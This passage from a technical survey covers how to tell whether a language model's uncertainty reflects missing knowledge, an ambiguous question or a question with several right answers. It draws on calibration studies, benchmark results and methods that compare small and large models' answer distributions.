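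The kind of post-training also seems to matter. In the same study, the base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, was much worse calibrated.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that fine-tuning on examples also worsens calibration somewhat. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on TriviaQA's trivia questions. For Olmo2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, the error was 0.163 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Different definitions of confidence may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of an answer's tokens, while the Mistral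 comparison uses the share of 50 sampled answers that have the same meaning.

Increasing a model's size reduces miscalibration but doesn't eliminate it. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the calibration error of the post-trained Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion, which means the largest model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

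Reinforcement learning for reasoning can make a model's confidence too high and also less useful for checking its answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO, a common training method for reasoning models, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more confident in its responses. The difference in average probability between its right and wrong responses also shrank.

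Asking the large model how sure it is does not reliably get around its distorted probabilities. Earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. In Tan and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, however, the two had nearly equal calibration error for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo2-7B, although stated confidence had the lower error for Qwen2.5-7B (0.289 against 0.341).

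According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. A checker that asks a large model to rate an answer should therefore present the answer as someone else's.

### The large model may have settled on one reading

Consider again the question of when *The Office* ended. A small model might split its probability evenly between 2003, for the British series, and 2013, for the American one, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the large model always assumes that the user means the American series, it answers 2013 with an entropy near zero. The comparison then suggests that the small model is missing a fact, although it has learned both dates.

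The underspecified questions of Goloburda and colleagues suggest that large models often commit to a reading in this way. GPT-5 drafted these questions from the single-answer ones. In one example from the researchers' instructions, a question about the first club to win three named football tournaments becomes one about the first to win "all three of those tournaments". Graduate students checked the 592 drafts, accepting 348 unchanged, editing 218 and rejecting 26. After similar checks on the single-answer and multiple-answer versions, 539 complete sets remained.

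Requests for clarification were rare in models of every size:

| Model | Accuracy on single-answer questions | Requests for clarification on underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 19 of 539 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.0% | 0 of 539 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.7% | 4 of 539 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.5% | 0 of 539 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 0 of 539 |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 knew far more of the answers than the other models, but they never asked for clarification. A more capable large model may therefore be just as prone to this error.

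The prompt probably made the result more extreme. The models were told to reply in one short sentence with only the answer, which discourages questions. Goloburda and colleagues say that better prompting could raise the clarification rates. They didn't compare the entropies of a small and a large model on the same question, so their study doesn't show how often an underspecified question leaves a small model uncertain and a large one confident.

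There is some evidence that the models can detect the problem even if they don't mention it. The researchers gave each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. For Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B, this probability was the best of the 16 uncertainty scores on a mix of clear and underspecified questions.

### The large model may be wrong

The large model can also be confident in a false answer, but its confidence can still correctly indicate that the small model is missing knowledge. Suppose the small model splits its probability between 1941 and 1942 as the year the US entered the Second World War, and the large model confidently gives 1942. "Missing knowledge" is still the correct label, because the question has one right answer and the small model can't identify it. The harm comes from replacing the small model's uncertainty with the large model's wrong date.

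Current models still answer many hard factual questions wrongly, and their error rates differ widely. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. It lets models decline to answer, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%.

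Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 11% of the time and otherwise declined or answered in part. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so about 7% of its full answers were wrong, compared with about 24% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, gave a wrong answer even less often when it didn't give the right one, 4% of the time.

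A model that declines more often may be the better checker even if it knows less, because the answers it does give are more reliable. But Artificial Analysis records what the models answer, not their token probabilities. Some wrong answers may have come from models whose probabilities were widely spread, and the comparison of entropies would not have counted those models as confident.

These results are much better than those from a year earlier. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Easier questions don't explain the improvement, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

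Error rates can be higher in longer conversations. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a set of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, gave false or unsupported information in about 60% of cases. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. GPT-5's rate was 71.8%, compared with 85.1% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. This supports using the larger model as the reference, but even GPT-5 was unreliable on this test.

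Stated confidence is also unreliable on hard questions. *BAS* (2026) tested it on SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, with five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini. The calibration errors were typically 60% to 90%. Adjusting the stated confidence to fit a set of questions with known answers reduced the errors to a few percent. This adjustment brings average confidence in line with average accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily show which answers are wrong. For example, a model that is right on 10% of the questions would be calibrated if its confidence were set to 10% on every answer.

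### How to tell the cases apart

Four checks can help to separate these explanations. The table gives the results to expect in each case:

| Why the large model is confident | Look in a reliable source | Reword the question | Run the large model's base version | Give the small model the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the only right answer | the source supports it and rules out the alternatives | same answer | also confident | entropy falls |
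| It memorised the passage | other wordings would also be accurate | confidence may fall | probably also confident | entropy stays high |
| Post-training narrowed its answers | several answers are right | other right answers may appear | unsure | entropy stays high |
| It settled on one reading | each reading has its own answer | answer changes if the new wording names another reading | may be unsure | entropy stays high until the user clarifies |
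| It is wrong | the source contradicts it | answer may change | may be less confident | entropy falls, if the question has one answer |

The other checks compare models with one another, so only a source can show that the large model is wrong, or that both models share the same wrong answer. The small model's other guesses are also worth looking up. If reliable sources support both "camel" and "scorpion" as desert animals, the question has more than one answer, even if the large model is confident in "camel".

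The source must also contain what the large model attributes to it. On HalluHard's research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. Its rate of claims that went beyond the cited source fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Checking only that the source exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

Rewording the question is especially useful for chat models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2's base and chat versions and finds that the chat version's answers depend more on how a question is phrased. A chat model may be certain each time and still answer "camel" to three wordings and "scorpion" to two. The entropy over those five answers is 0.97 bits, even if the entropy for each wording is near zero. If the answer never changes, the model may be right or may be repeating the same mistake.

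When a question may be underspecified, ordinary paraphrases can preserve the ambiguity. It is better to write out each possible reading, such as "When did the British version of *The Office* end?" and the same question about the American version. If the answers differ, the original question needed clarification.

Running the large model's base version tests whether post-training caused the confidence. Tan and colleagues pass the post-trained model's answer through its base version and use the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. For Qwen2.5-72B on TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error from 0.209 to 0.044. The same forward pass gives the base model's entropy at each token, which the labelling method needs. If the base model is unsure where the chat model is certain, post-training has probably narrowed the range of outputs.

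The base version is a better but imperfect reference. On SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions, it cut the error for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.60 to 0.32, which is still large. The base model should also score or give the answer directly, because in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models that reasoned step by step about maths problems were underconfident. The check also requires the base model's weights, so it can't be used for most closed models.

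The remaining check gives the small model the relevant facts and measures its entropy again. If it was unsure which country Vänern is in, a sentence placing the lake in Sweden should remove that uncertainty. For *The Office*, the prompt could state the year each series ended. If the model is still split between the two years, its remaining uncertainty is only about which series the user meant.

A fall in entropy can be misleading, because the small model may simply copy whatever the prompt contains. Ahdritz and colleagues built an automatic test on the idea that models copy more readily when they lack knowledge. The test worked on LLaMA models but failed on the Pythia family, so it is best to try some open questions first. If putting "Sweden has beautiful landscapes" in the prompt makes the small model just as certain that "landscapes" must follow "Sweden has beautiful", its response to the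 sentence about Vänern is little evidence of what it was missing.

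## What does it mean when both models are uncertain?

When both models are uncertain, the text may allow several continuations, or both models may lack the same knowledge. This pattern is more common than one where the large model is confident, but it is weaker evidence, because even a well-calibrated model can be uncertain for either reason.

Ahdritz and colleagues call their high-entropy group a catch-all. It includes tokens with several valid continuations, tokens that depend on facts neither model knows, and tokens that fit both descriptions. They give this as one reason to use the best large model available.

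### How different cases get the same label

Suppose both models answer the question about a princess in *Frozen* with "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%. Each model's entropy is 0.91 bits. These percentages match the true answer distribution that Tomov and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, so neither model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge.

Now suppose someone asks for the birth year of an obscure composer, and the large model gives three years probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its entropy is

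0.4 × 1.32 + 2 × 0.3 × 1.74 ≈ 1.57 bits.

Only one year is right, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The large model lacks 1.32 bits of information if the right year is its top choice and 1.74 bits if it is one of the other two. But if the small model's entropy is also about 1.57 bits, comparing the two models' entropies suggests that the question is open, as it does for the princesses.

An entropy cutoff wouldn't separate the two cases. The missing fact has the higher entropy here, but a question with eight equally good answers would have 3 bits of entropy.

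Many questions involve both unavoidable uncertainty and missing knowledge. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and both models assign a probability of 0.25 to each of the same four candidates, which include those two answers. Each model's entropy is 2 bits, of which 1 bit is unavoidable and 1 bit comes from missing knowledge. If we use the large model's distribution as the true one, the small model appears to have no missing knowledge.

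Underspecified questions also make uncertainty harder to interpret. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides a model's uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and randomness in how the model picks its words, but notes that these overlap in practice. For example, an ambiguous prompt can spread the model's probability over several readings, which also makes the sampled answers more random.

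For a calibrated model, there is an exact relationship between the average entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives it as

average entropy = average aleatoric uncertainty + average epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a model forecasts 100 coin flips, half with fair coins and half with trick coins that always land the same way. If it can't tell the coins apart and gives heads 50% each time, its average entropy is 1 bit. Only half a bit of that is unavoidable, because the trick coins' flips are predictable in principle. Similarly, a calibrated large model's entropy overstates how inherently unpredictable the text is, on average, by exactly the amount of knowledge the model lacks. The equation can't show which tokens account for the excess.

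### Comparing the full distributions

Entropy also ignores which answers a model favours. In each row of this table, both models have an entropy of 1 bit, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence shows how far their predictions differ:

| Small model, 0.5 each | Large model, 0.5 each | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1921, 1922 | 1921, 1922 | 0 bits |
| 1921, 1922 | 1922, 1923 | 0.5 bits |
| 1921, 1922 | 1923, 1924 | 1 bit |

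Overlap suggests that the two models have learned the same set of possible answers, as we would expect if the question were open and both models knew the answers. But models that learned from the same text can also share a gap in knowledge. If two websites give different birth years for the composer, both models may split their probability between those years. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that disagreement between models understates missing knowledge when their training data is similar, and Ahdritz and colleagues deliberately pair models with the same training data.

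If the two models' answers don't overlap, the conclusion is firmer but narrower. Their distributions differ, so they can't both match the true one, and at least one model is missing something. If the question has only one right answer, at least one model has left it out.

However, the two models can give entirely different answers without either being wrong, because some questions have many right answers. Asked for a desert animal, one model might choose between "camel" and "scorpion" and the other between "jerboa" and "addax". Neither model's list is complete, but all four answers are right. Hamidieh and colleagues list such questions as a weakness of their method.

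Sampling can also make identical distributions look different. Suppose both models spread their probability evenly over the same 20 answers, and a user draws ten answers from each. On average, about 60% of the answers drawn from one model will be missing from the other's sample. Comparing token probabilities avoids this problem, but the user needs access to them.

### Testing disagreement against known answer distributions

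To test whether disagreement between models reveals missing knowledge, researchers need questions whose true answer distribution they know. Tomov and colleagues built two such collections, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, from AmbigQA and from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), a set of 2,042 questions that each have several right answers.

First, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each question to ask for a single answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" The model also picked out a keyword from each question. The researchers then searched about 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and an accepted answer.

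A passage can mention both Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that he founded the company. It may only call him the CEO, for example. The researchers therefore had another model, Gemma 3 12B, check each passage, and they counted only those that supported the answer. For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 and an entropy of about 1.58 bits. They then dropped every question that had an answer with no supporting passages, which left 468 questions in MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*.

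They then tested an ensemble of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Its uncertainty score was the mutual information, which measures how much the models' predictions differ:

MI = H(average prediction) − average of the models' own entropies

With two equally weighted models, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The researchers measured how well each score ranked questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, on the same scale as AUROC. For comparison, the table includes the entropy of each base model's own answers, grouped by meaning:

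| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among three base models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement among three instruction-tuned models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of a single base model | 0.80 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

On questions with several right answers, disagreement among the base models was no better than a single model's entropy. The uncertainty scores also got worse as the true answers became more spread out. On the most ambiguous questions, many of them ranked the cases in the wrong order more than half the time.

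Proposition 3.4 in the same paper explains why this can happen. However much the models in an ensemble disagree, their average prediction has zero epistemic uncertainty if the true distribution equals that average. If one model is certain of answer A and the other is certain of answer B, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is 1 bit whether both answers are right and equally likely, which makes the average perfect, or only A is right, which leaves the average missing 1 bit of information.

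The benchmark assumes that the share of supporting passages is the right probability for an answer. Tomov and colleagues cite evidence that models' probabilities correlate with these counts, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies as their training data grows. The counts also don't measure how good an answer is. Wikipedia may mention one diabetes drug more often than another for reasons unrelated to which one a doctor should prescribe.

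The exact source of the counts seems to matter little. Counts from RedPajama and the Pile, two other large text collections, gave similar distributions. When the researchers allowed for error in the Wikipedia counts, the scores fell slightly further.

The selection of questions is a bigger problem for studying facts that neither model knows. Dropping questions with an unsupported answer favours well-documented facts, so the benchmark has few cases like the obscure composer. All the answers are also short. Many AmbigQA questions have several answers only because they can be read in several ways, so AmbigQA\* mixes underspecified questions with truly open ones.

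### Does the result apply to a larger reference model?

The experiment doesn't directly test the large-model method, which measures a smaller model against a larger one assumed to be closer to the truth. The ensemble's models have 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the score treats them equally.

Proposition 3.3 shows that a model's own prediction can't reveal its epistemic uncertainty, and the same proof works for a score calculated from two models' predictions. The large model therefore helps only if there is reason to believe its distribution is close to the truth.

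Tomov and colleagues found some support for that belief. They compared Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On average, the larger ones were closer to the true distributions and had lower entropy.

The large model's own entropy was a poor guide to how much knowledge it lacked. On MAQA\*, ranking questions by entropy to match their true epistemic uncertainty scored 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that small models often know none of the answers and respond almost arbitrarily, so their high entropy often does reflect missing knowledge. When the 27-billion-parameter model is uncertain, its entropy is almost no help in predicting whether a better model would also be uncertain.

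A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could use the 27-billion-parameter model's answers as a stand-in for the true distribution, calculate how far the 1-billion-parameter model's answers are from them, and check whether that distance ranks the questions in the same order as the Wikipedia counts. Tomov and colleagues have published their data and code but did not run this comparison.

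Ahdritz and colleagues tried to build a different direct test from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They chose relationships in which many items share one answer, such as places and their countries, and wrote prompts in both directions. For example, "Stockholm is located in" has one right continuation, while "Sweden is home to" has many. They kept only pairs for which Wikidata listed at least five answers to the second kind of prompt. Uncertainty should then be epistemic on the first kind and largely aleatoric on the second, so no large model is needed to supply the labels.

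The attempt failed. The researchers couldn't write a diverse enough set of prompts, and the models didn't respond to them as expected. Wikidata's categories were often too broad for a prompt to sound natural in both directions. The researchers suggest using narrower categories, writing better prompts and removing questions that a large model gets wrong. Removing those questions would make the labels cleaner, but it would also remove many of the facts that neither model knows, which are the cases where testing the large-model method matters most.

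### Ruling out an underspecified question

Even without a general test, a user can try to narrow down the cause of the uncertainty in a particular case. A good first step is to check whether the question has several readings, because the user can resolve that ambiguity directly.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have one model write several possible clarifications of a question. A second model, which can be the same one, then answers each clarified version. If X is the question, C a clarification and Y the answer, the entropy of the averaged answers splits into two parts:

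H(Y|X) = I(Y; C|X) + average of H(Y|X, C)

A model's uncertainty about a question can be split into two parts. The first is how much its answers depend on how the question is clarified, and the second is how uncertain it remains once the question is clear.

The question "When did *The Office* end?" could refer to the American or the British series, so each series gets its own clarification. If the model is certain of 2013 for the American series but splits its probability evenly between 2002 and 2003 for the British one, the averaged prediction is 0.5 for 2013 and 0.25 each for 2002 and 2003, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. After clarification, the entropy is 0 for the American series and 1 bit for the British one, or 0.5 bits on average. The remaining 1 bit comes from not knowing which series the question means.

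Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions, using the first part of the sum to detect ambiguity. The AUROC was 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for methods that didn't clarify the question. It rose to 0.90 with the dataset's own clarifications, so the main difficulty is finding the right readings. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only to someone who has read a Wikipedia article or two. On a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions, where the readings were easier to spot, the AUROC was 0.81 with generated clarifications and 0.97 with the dataset's own.

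The large model could therefore first write out the possible readings of a question, and both models could then answer each one. Hou and colleagues did not test this.

Clarification also doesn't help with questions that are clear but have several right answers. No added detail about what the user means will decide between Elsa and Anna, so all 0.91 bits stay in the second part of the sum. Hou and colleagues assume that ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and only on that assumption do they treat the second part as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

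Another option, which needs less computation, is to train a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did this using uncertainty scores and other features, and reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA. Even these modest predictions helped detect errors. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, adding the predicted ambiguity to an error predictor based on entropy over answers grouped by meaning raised its score from 0.42 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. However, the classifier needs training questions that someone has already labelled as clear or ambiguous.

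In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to medical questions such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which leaves out the patient's condition and medical history. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to detect vague questions, so that the system could ask for details before answering. This improved accuracy by an average of 9.48% across four models. However, the vague questions were rewritten versions of clear ones, so the classifier may have partly learned differences in wording rather than vagueness. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise this concern about another study with a similar design.

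The sampled answers can also reveal different readings of the question, especially if they include reasons. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some of the model's answers name Robert Borden and mention that he served until July, while others name Arthur Meighen, who took office in July. The model knows the facts, and the uncertainty comes from the phrase "in 1920".

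Nan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-mini read ten answers to each uncertain question and decide whether the cause was ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. They had no correct labels to compare with, so they clarified every question and measured how far the entropy fell. If the diagnoses were right, clarification should help most with the questions that o1-mini had called ambiguous:

| Diagnosis | Fall in entropy, Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA | Fall in entropy, GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA |
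|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 37% | 42% |
| Both | 28% | 32% |
| Missing knowledge | 24% | 30% |

The rows are in the expected order, but the differences are small. Even where the diagnosis was only missing knowledge, clarification reduced the entropy by at least a quarter, or almost a quarter for Llama-3-8B, so many of these diagnoses may have been wrong or incomplete. When Llama-3-8B diagnosed its own answers, the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 13 percentage points to 6.

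A model may also be biased towards one explanation for the uncertainty. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models tend to label a question ambiguous and seldom report that they lack the ability to answer it. A claim that the question is ambiguous is therefore more convincing if the model can write out the possible readings and those readings have different answers.

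### Looking for a fact that neither model knows

If the question is clear, the next step is to give both models a reliable source. For the obscure composer, a biography that states the birth year should bring both entropies close to zero. If the source supports several answers, the question is open.

Nan and colleagues tested a version of this on physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The diagnosing model named the concept that seemed to be missing, and a web search supplied a short passage about it. On the physics questions where GPT-4o had been uncertain, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72% and its entropy fell by 47%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose only from 28% to 35%, and its entropy fell by 13%.

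A model can remain uncertain after reading the source even when the question has a settled answer. Nan and colleagues inspected 40 of these questions by hand and found that the model still answered 23 wrongly after reading the passage, usually because of faulty logic or errors in long calculations. Each question had one right answer, and the models lacked a skill needed to find it, not just a fact.

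When no reliable source is available, a still larger model may be able to answer the question. If its entropy is near zero, the case is like any other in which the larger model is confident, and the same caveats apply. If it is also uncertain, the possible explanations remain the same.

*REAL Sampling* (2024) estimates the entropy of a model larger than any available. It measures the entropy at the same token for models of several sizes from one family and extrapolates the trend to larger sizes. Suppose three models of increasing size have entropies of 2.6, 2.1 and 1.85 bits. The second drop is half the first, so if the drops keep halving, the entropy will level off at 1.6 bits. The paper reports that the entropy of a model with 6.9 billion parameters was still far above the estimated limit, which suggests that much of the uncertainty of models this size is reducible.

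This estimate depends on entropy changing smoothly with model size. If none of the models has learned the composer's birth year, their entropies may barely change with size, and the curve will look like that of an open question, even though a larger model that has seen the right document could answer with certainty.

### Checking whether several answers are right

The simplest way to look for positive evidence that a question is open is to also ask each model for all the right answers instead of one. A model that knows the three parts of the fire triangle may name a different part each time it is asked for one, but its full list should stay the same. If the model is guessing, the list is more likely to change.

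Yang and colleagues asked for full lists in this way and found that self-consistency remained useful. They drew five responses per question from five models, including GPT-4, and measured how well agreement among them predicted correctness. On factual questions, the average AUROC was 0.81 for questions with one answer and 0.79 for questions with several. The AUROC for entropy at the first token of each answer, which they tested on a different set of six models, fell more, from 0.75 to 0.68.

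This result need not contradict the near-chance scores that Tomov and colleagues found on questions from the same source, because the two studies measured different things. Tomov and colleagues asked for one answer at a time and tested whether the scores tracked the distance between two distributions, whereas Yang and colleagues asked for every answer and tested whether the listed answers were right. Asking for a list removes much of the variation that comes from having to choose one answer. It works best when the list is short and complete, so it is less suited to naming a desert animal or predicting the next word of a sentence. A model can also give the same wrong list every time.

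For ordinary text, researchers can compare the large model's predictions with the next words people supply. If people's words vary as widely as the predictions and overlap with them, the text probably does allow several continuations. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) compares models with people using the Provo Corpus, in which many people read the same beginning of a passage and each supplied the next word. It found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT all matched the human distributions poorly. These models are old, but the result shows that a model's spread of probability can differ from the real variety in how people write.

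Human answers are a good reference for completing "Sweden has beautiful", where any natural continuation is valid. They are much less useful for facts such as the composer's birth year, because people's guesses would vary too.

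## What if the small model is confident?

A check that runs only when the small model is uncertain, like the labelling method of Ahdritz and colleagues, never catches its confident mistakes. Someone who wants to know which answers to trust has to decide whether to run the large model on the confident answers too. Researchers disagree about whether this is a good use of computing power.

### What the large model's response suggests

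If both models confidently give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right. When both say that people with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, there is little reason to look further. Agreement is weaker evidence if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

If the large model confidently gives a different answer and the question has only one right answer, at least one model is wrong. The large model is more likely to be right, but less likely than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the small model is right on 80% of the questions it answers confidently, and the large model is right on 90% of the same questions. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 28% of the questions. The large model is right in 64% of those disagreements, and neither model is right in 7%. The small model is right in the other 29%, where always switching to the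 large model's answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the weaker model was right. They asked Llama-3-70B ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. The weaker Mixtral-8x7B answered Chris Rea all ten times.

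Disagreement can also be harmless, because both answers may be right, like "camel" and "scorpion" for a desert animal.

In the remaining case, the small model is confident and the large one is uncertain. Suppose the small model gives 1921 a probability of 0.98 as an obscure composer's birth year and gives two other years 0.01 each, while the large model gives the same three years 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The small model's entropy is only 0.16 bits, so a check triggered by high entropy would skip this question. But if we take the large model's distribution as the true one, the small model's epistemic uncertainty is about 2.4 bits. The most likely explanation is that the small model is guessing with too much confidence.

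*Blind Spots* (2026) found this kind of overconfidence in small models that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. Before starting each task, the models estimated their chance of success. On one set of tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's average estimate was 38 percentage points above its real success rate, compared with 13 points for the large model, GLM-5.2. These are stated estimates, so they may not match the models' token probabilities.

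The small model may also be right to be confident when the large model is uncertain. It may put nearly all its probability on one of several right answers, such as "Elsa" for a princess in *Frozen*, while the large model divides its probability between Elsa and Anna. Or it may have learned something that the large model didn't, for example because a company trained it on internal documents.

### Calling the second model only in the middle range

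Xue and colleagues want to avoid paying for a second model when it is unlikely to change the verdict. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. Draw ten answers from the model under test. A separate model scores how far each answer implies each of the others, from 0 to 1. The inconsistency score is 1 minus the average. If it is below a lower threshold, accept the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer as wrong.
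2. If the score falls between the thresholds, draw ten answers from the checking model and compare them with the first ten in the same way. Flag the answer if the inconsistency between the two models is above a third threshold.

On the song question, Llama-3-70B's inconsistency score was 0.183, so a lower threshold of 0.2 would have accepted its wrong answer, Elkie Brooks, without a check. The inconsistency between the two models was 0.922, which would have exposed the error.

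Before designing the algorithm, Xue and colleagues estimated how well self-consistency alone could predict a model's errors. They trained a neural network to make that prediction from the full grid of pairwise scores among the model's ten answers, and treated its performance as an approximate ceiling. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, the best existing self-consistency methods came close to this ceiling for all three models tested. Adding scores that compared these answers with a second model's raised the ceiling, even when the second model was weaker than the one being tested. A simple weighted average of the two inconsistency scores came close to the higher ceiling. The true ceilings could be higher, because a better network might find patterns this one missed.

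The researchers then tested the two-stage algorithm on all 20 pairings of five models, using SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. When Llama-3-70B was the checking model, these were the smallest shares of questions it had to check to achieve a given part of the improvement in AUROC:

| Dataset | For 70% of the gain | For 90% | For 95% | Largest gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 0.10 |
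| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 0.10 |
| Natural Questions | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% | 0.07 |

Keeping 95% of the gain therefore saves only 13.5% to 28% of the calls, so the "middle range" covers most of the questions. Checking 40% to 49% of the questions saves more calls but gives only 70% of the gain.

More calls to the checking model kept improving the results when it was stronger than the model it checked. When it was weaker, performance peaked at an intermediate number of calls, presumably because its answers were less reliable than very high or very low self-consistency. So if the checking model is much more capable, these results support limiting calls to it to save money, but not to improve accuracy.

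The algorithm needs questions with known answers to set its thresholds, and the researchers used 400. Thresholds set on one group of questions worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset.

*Predicting on the Edge* (Narayan, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), an older study, gives stronger evidence for leaving confident answers alone. It compared versions of Google's T5 model with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on the task in question. The larger versions did better than the smallest mainly on the examples where the smallest was least certain. On many of the others they were no better, and on some datasets they were worse. In a test of spotting toxic Wikipedia comments, the smallest model passed only the 15% of cases it was least certain about to the largest, and the pair was more accurate than the largest model alone.

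However, Narayan and colleagues tested whether the large model gives better answers, which matters for deferral (passing a query to the large model), not whether it can detect the small model's errors. A large model that is no more accurate than the small one on a group of questions can still disagree with it mostly where the small one is wrong. Four of their six tasks also involved choosing from a short list of labels, and every version had learned from the same labelled examples, so the results may not carry over to factual questions put to a chat model.

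### Checking the most confident answers

Hamidieh and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and name Xue and colleagues' rule as one that overlooks confident errors. Their five similar-sized models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks included seven kinds of question answering, along with maths problems, German-to-English translation and news summaries. Llama-3-70B judged which answers were correct.

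The researchers pooled the tasks and sorted the answers into thirds by internal uncertainty, which is low when a model's own answers are similar. They then compared the cross-model part of the uncertainty, the extra disagreement with other models, between right and wrong answers. In the most self-consistent third, it was higher for wrong answers, and the difference shrank as self-consistency fell. Among the most confident 5% of answers, it was still significantly higher for wrong answers.

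Pooling the tasks could have exaggerated this result. Translations tend to be both correct and similar across models, so disagreement might partly separate easy tasks from hard ones. But the researchers found the same pattern in the most self-consistent third when they looked at each task separately. The top 5% is a small group, roughly 250 answers across all the models, because each task had only 100 prompts.

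Adding the cross-model part to the internal uncertainty also improved error detection overall, raising the AUROC on the pooled data from 0.707 to 0.746. The largest gains on individual tasks were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on the conversational questions of CoQA and 0.13 on translation. The HotpotQA gain is the most convincing, because each model got 29 to 42 of its 100 questions wrong. On CoQA the models were 93% to 97% accurate, so each AUROC is based on only three to seven wrong answers.

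The approach also helped with two larger commercial models, both now old, on SimpleQA's difficult factual questions. Adding other models' answers raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Self-consistency alone was barely better than chance (0.5) for Claude's answers.

More answers from the same model don't replace an answer from a second model. In a test on TriviaQA, 20 answers from one model gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84, while one answer from each of five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. If a model strongly favors a wrong answer, it will mostly repeat it.

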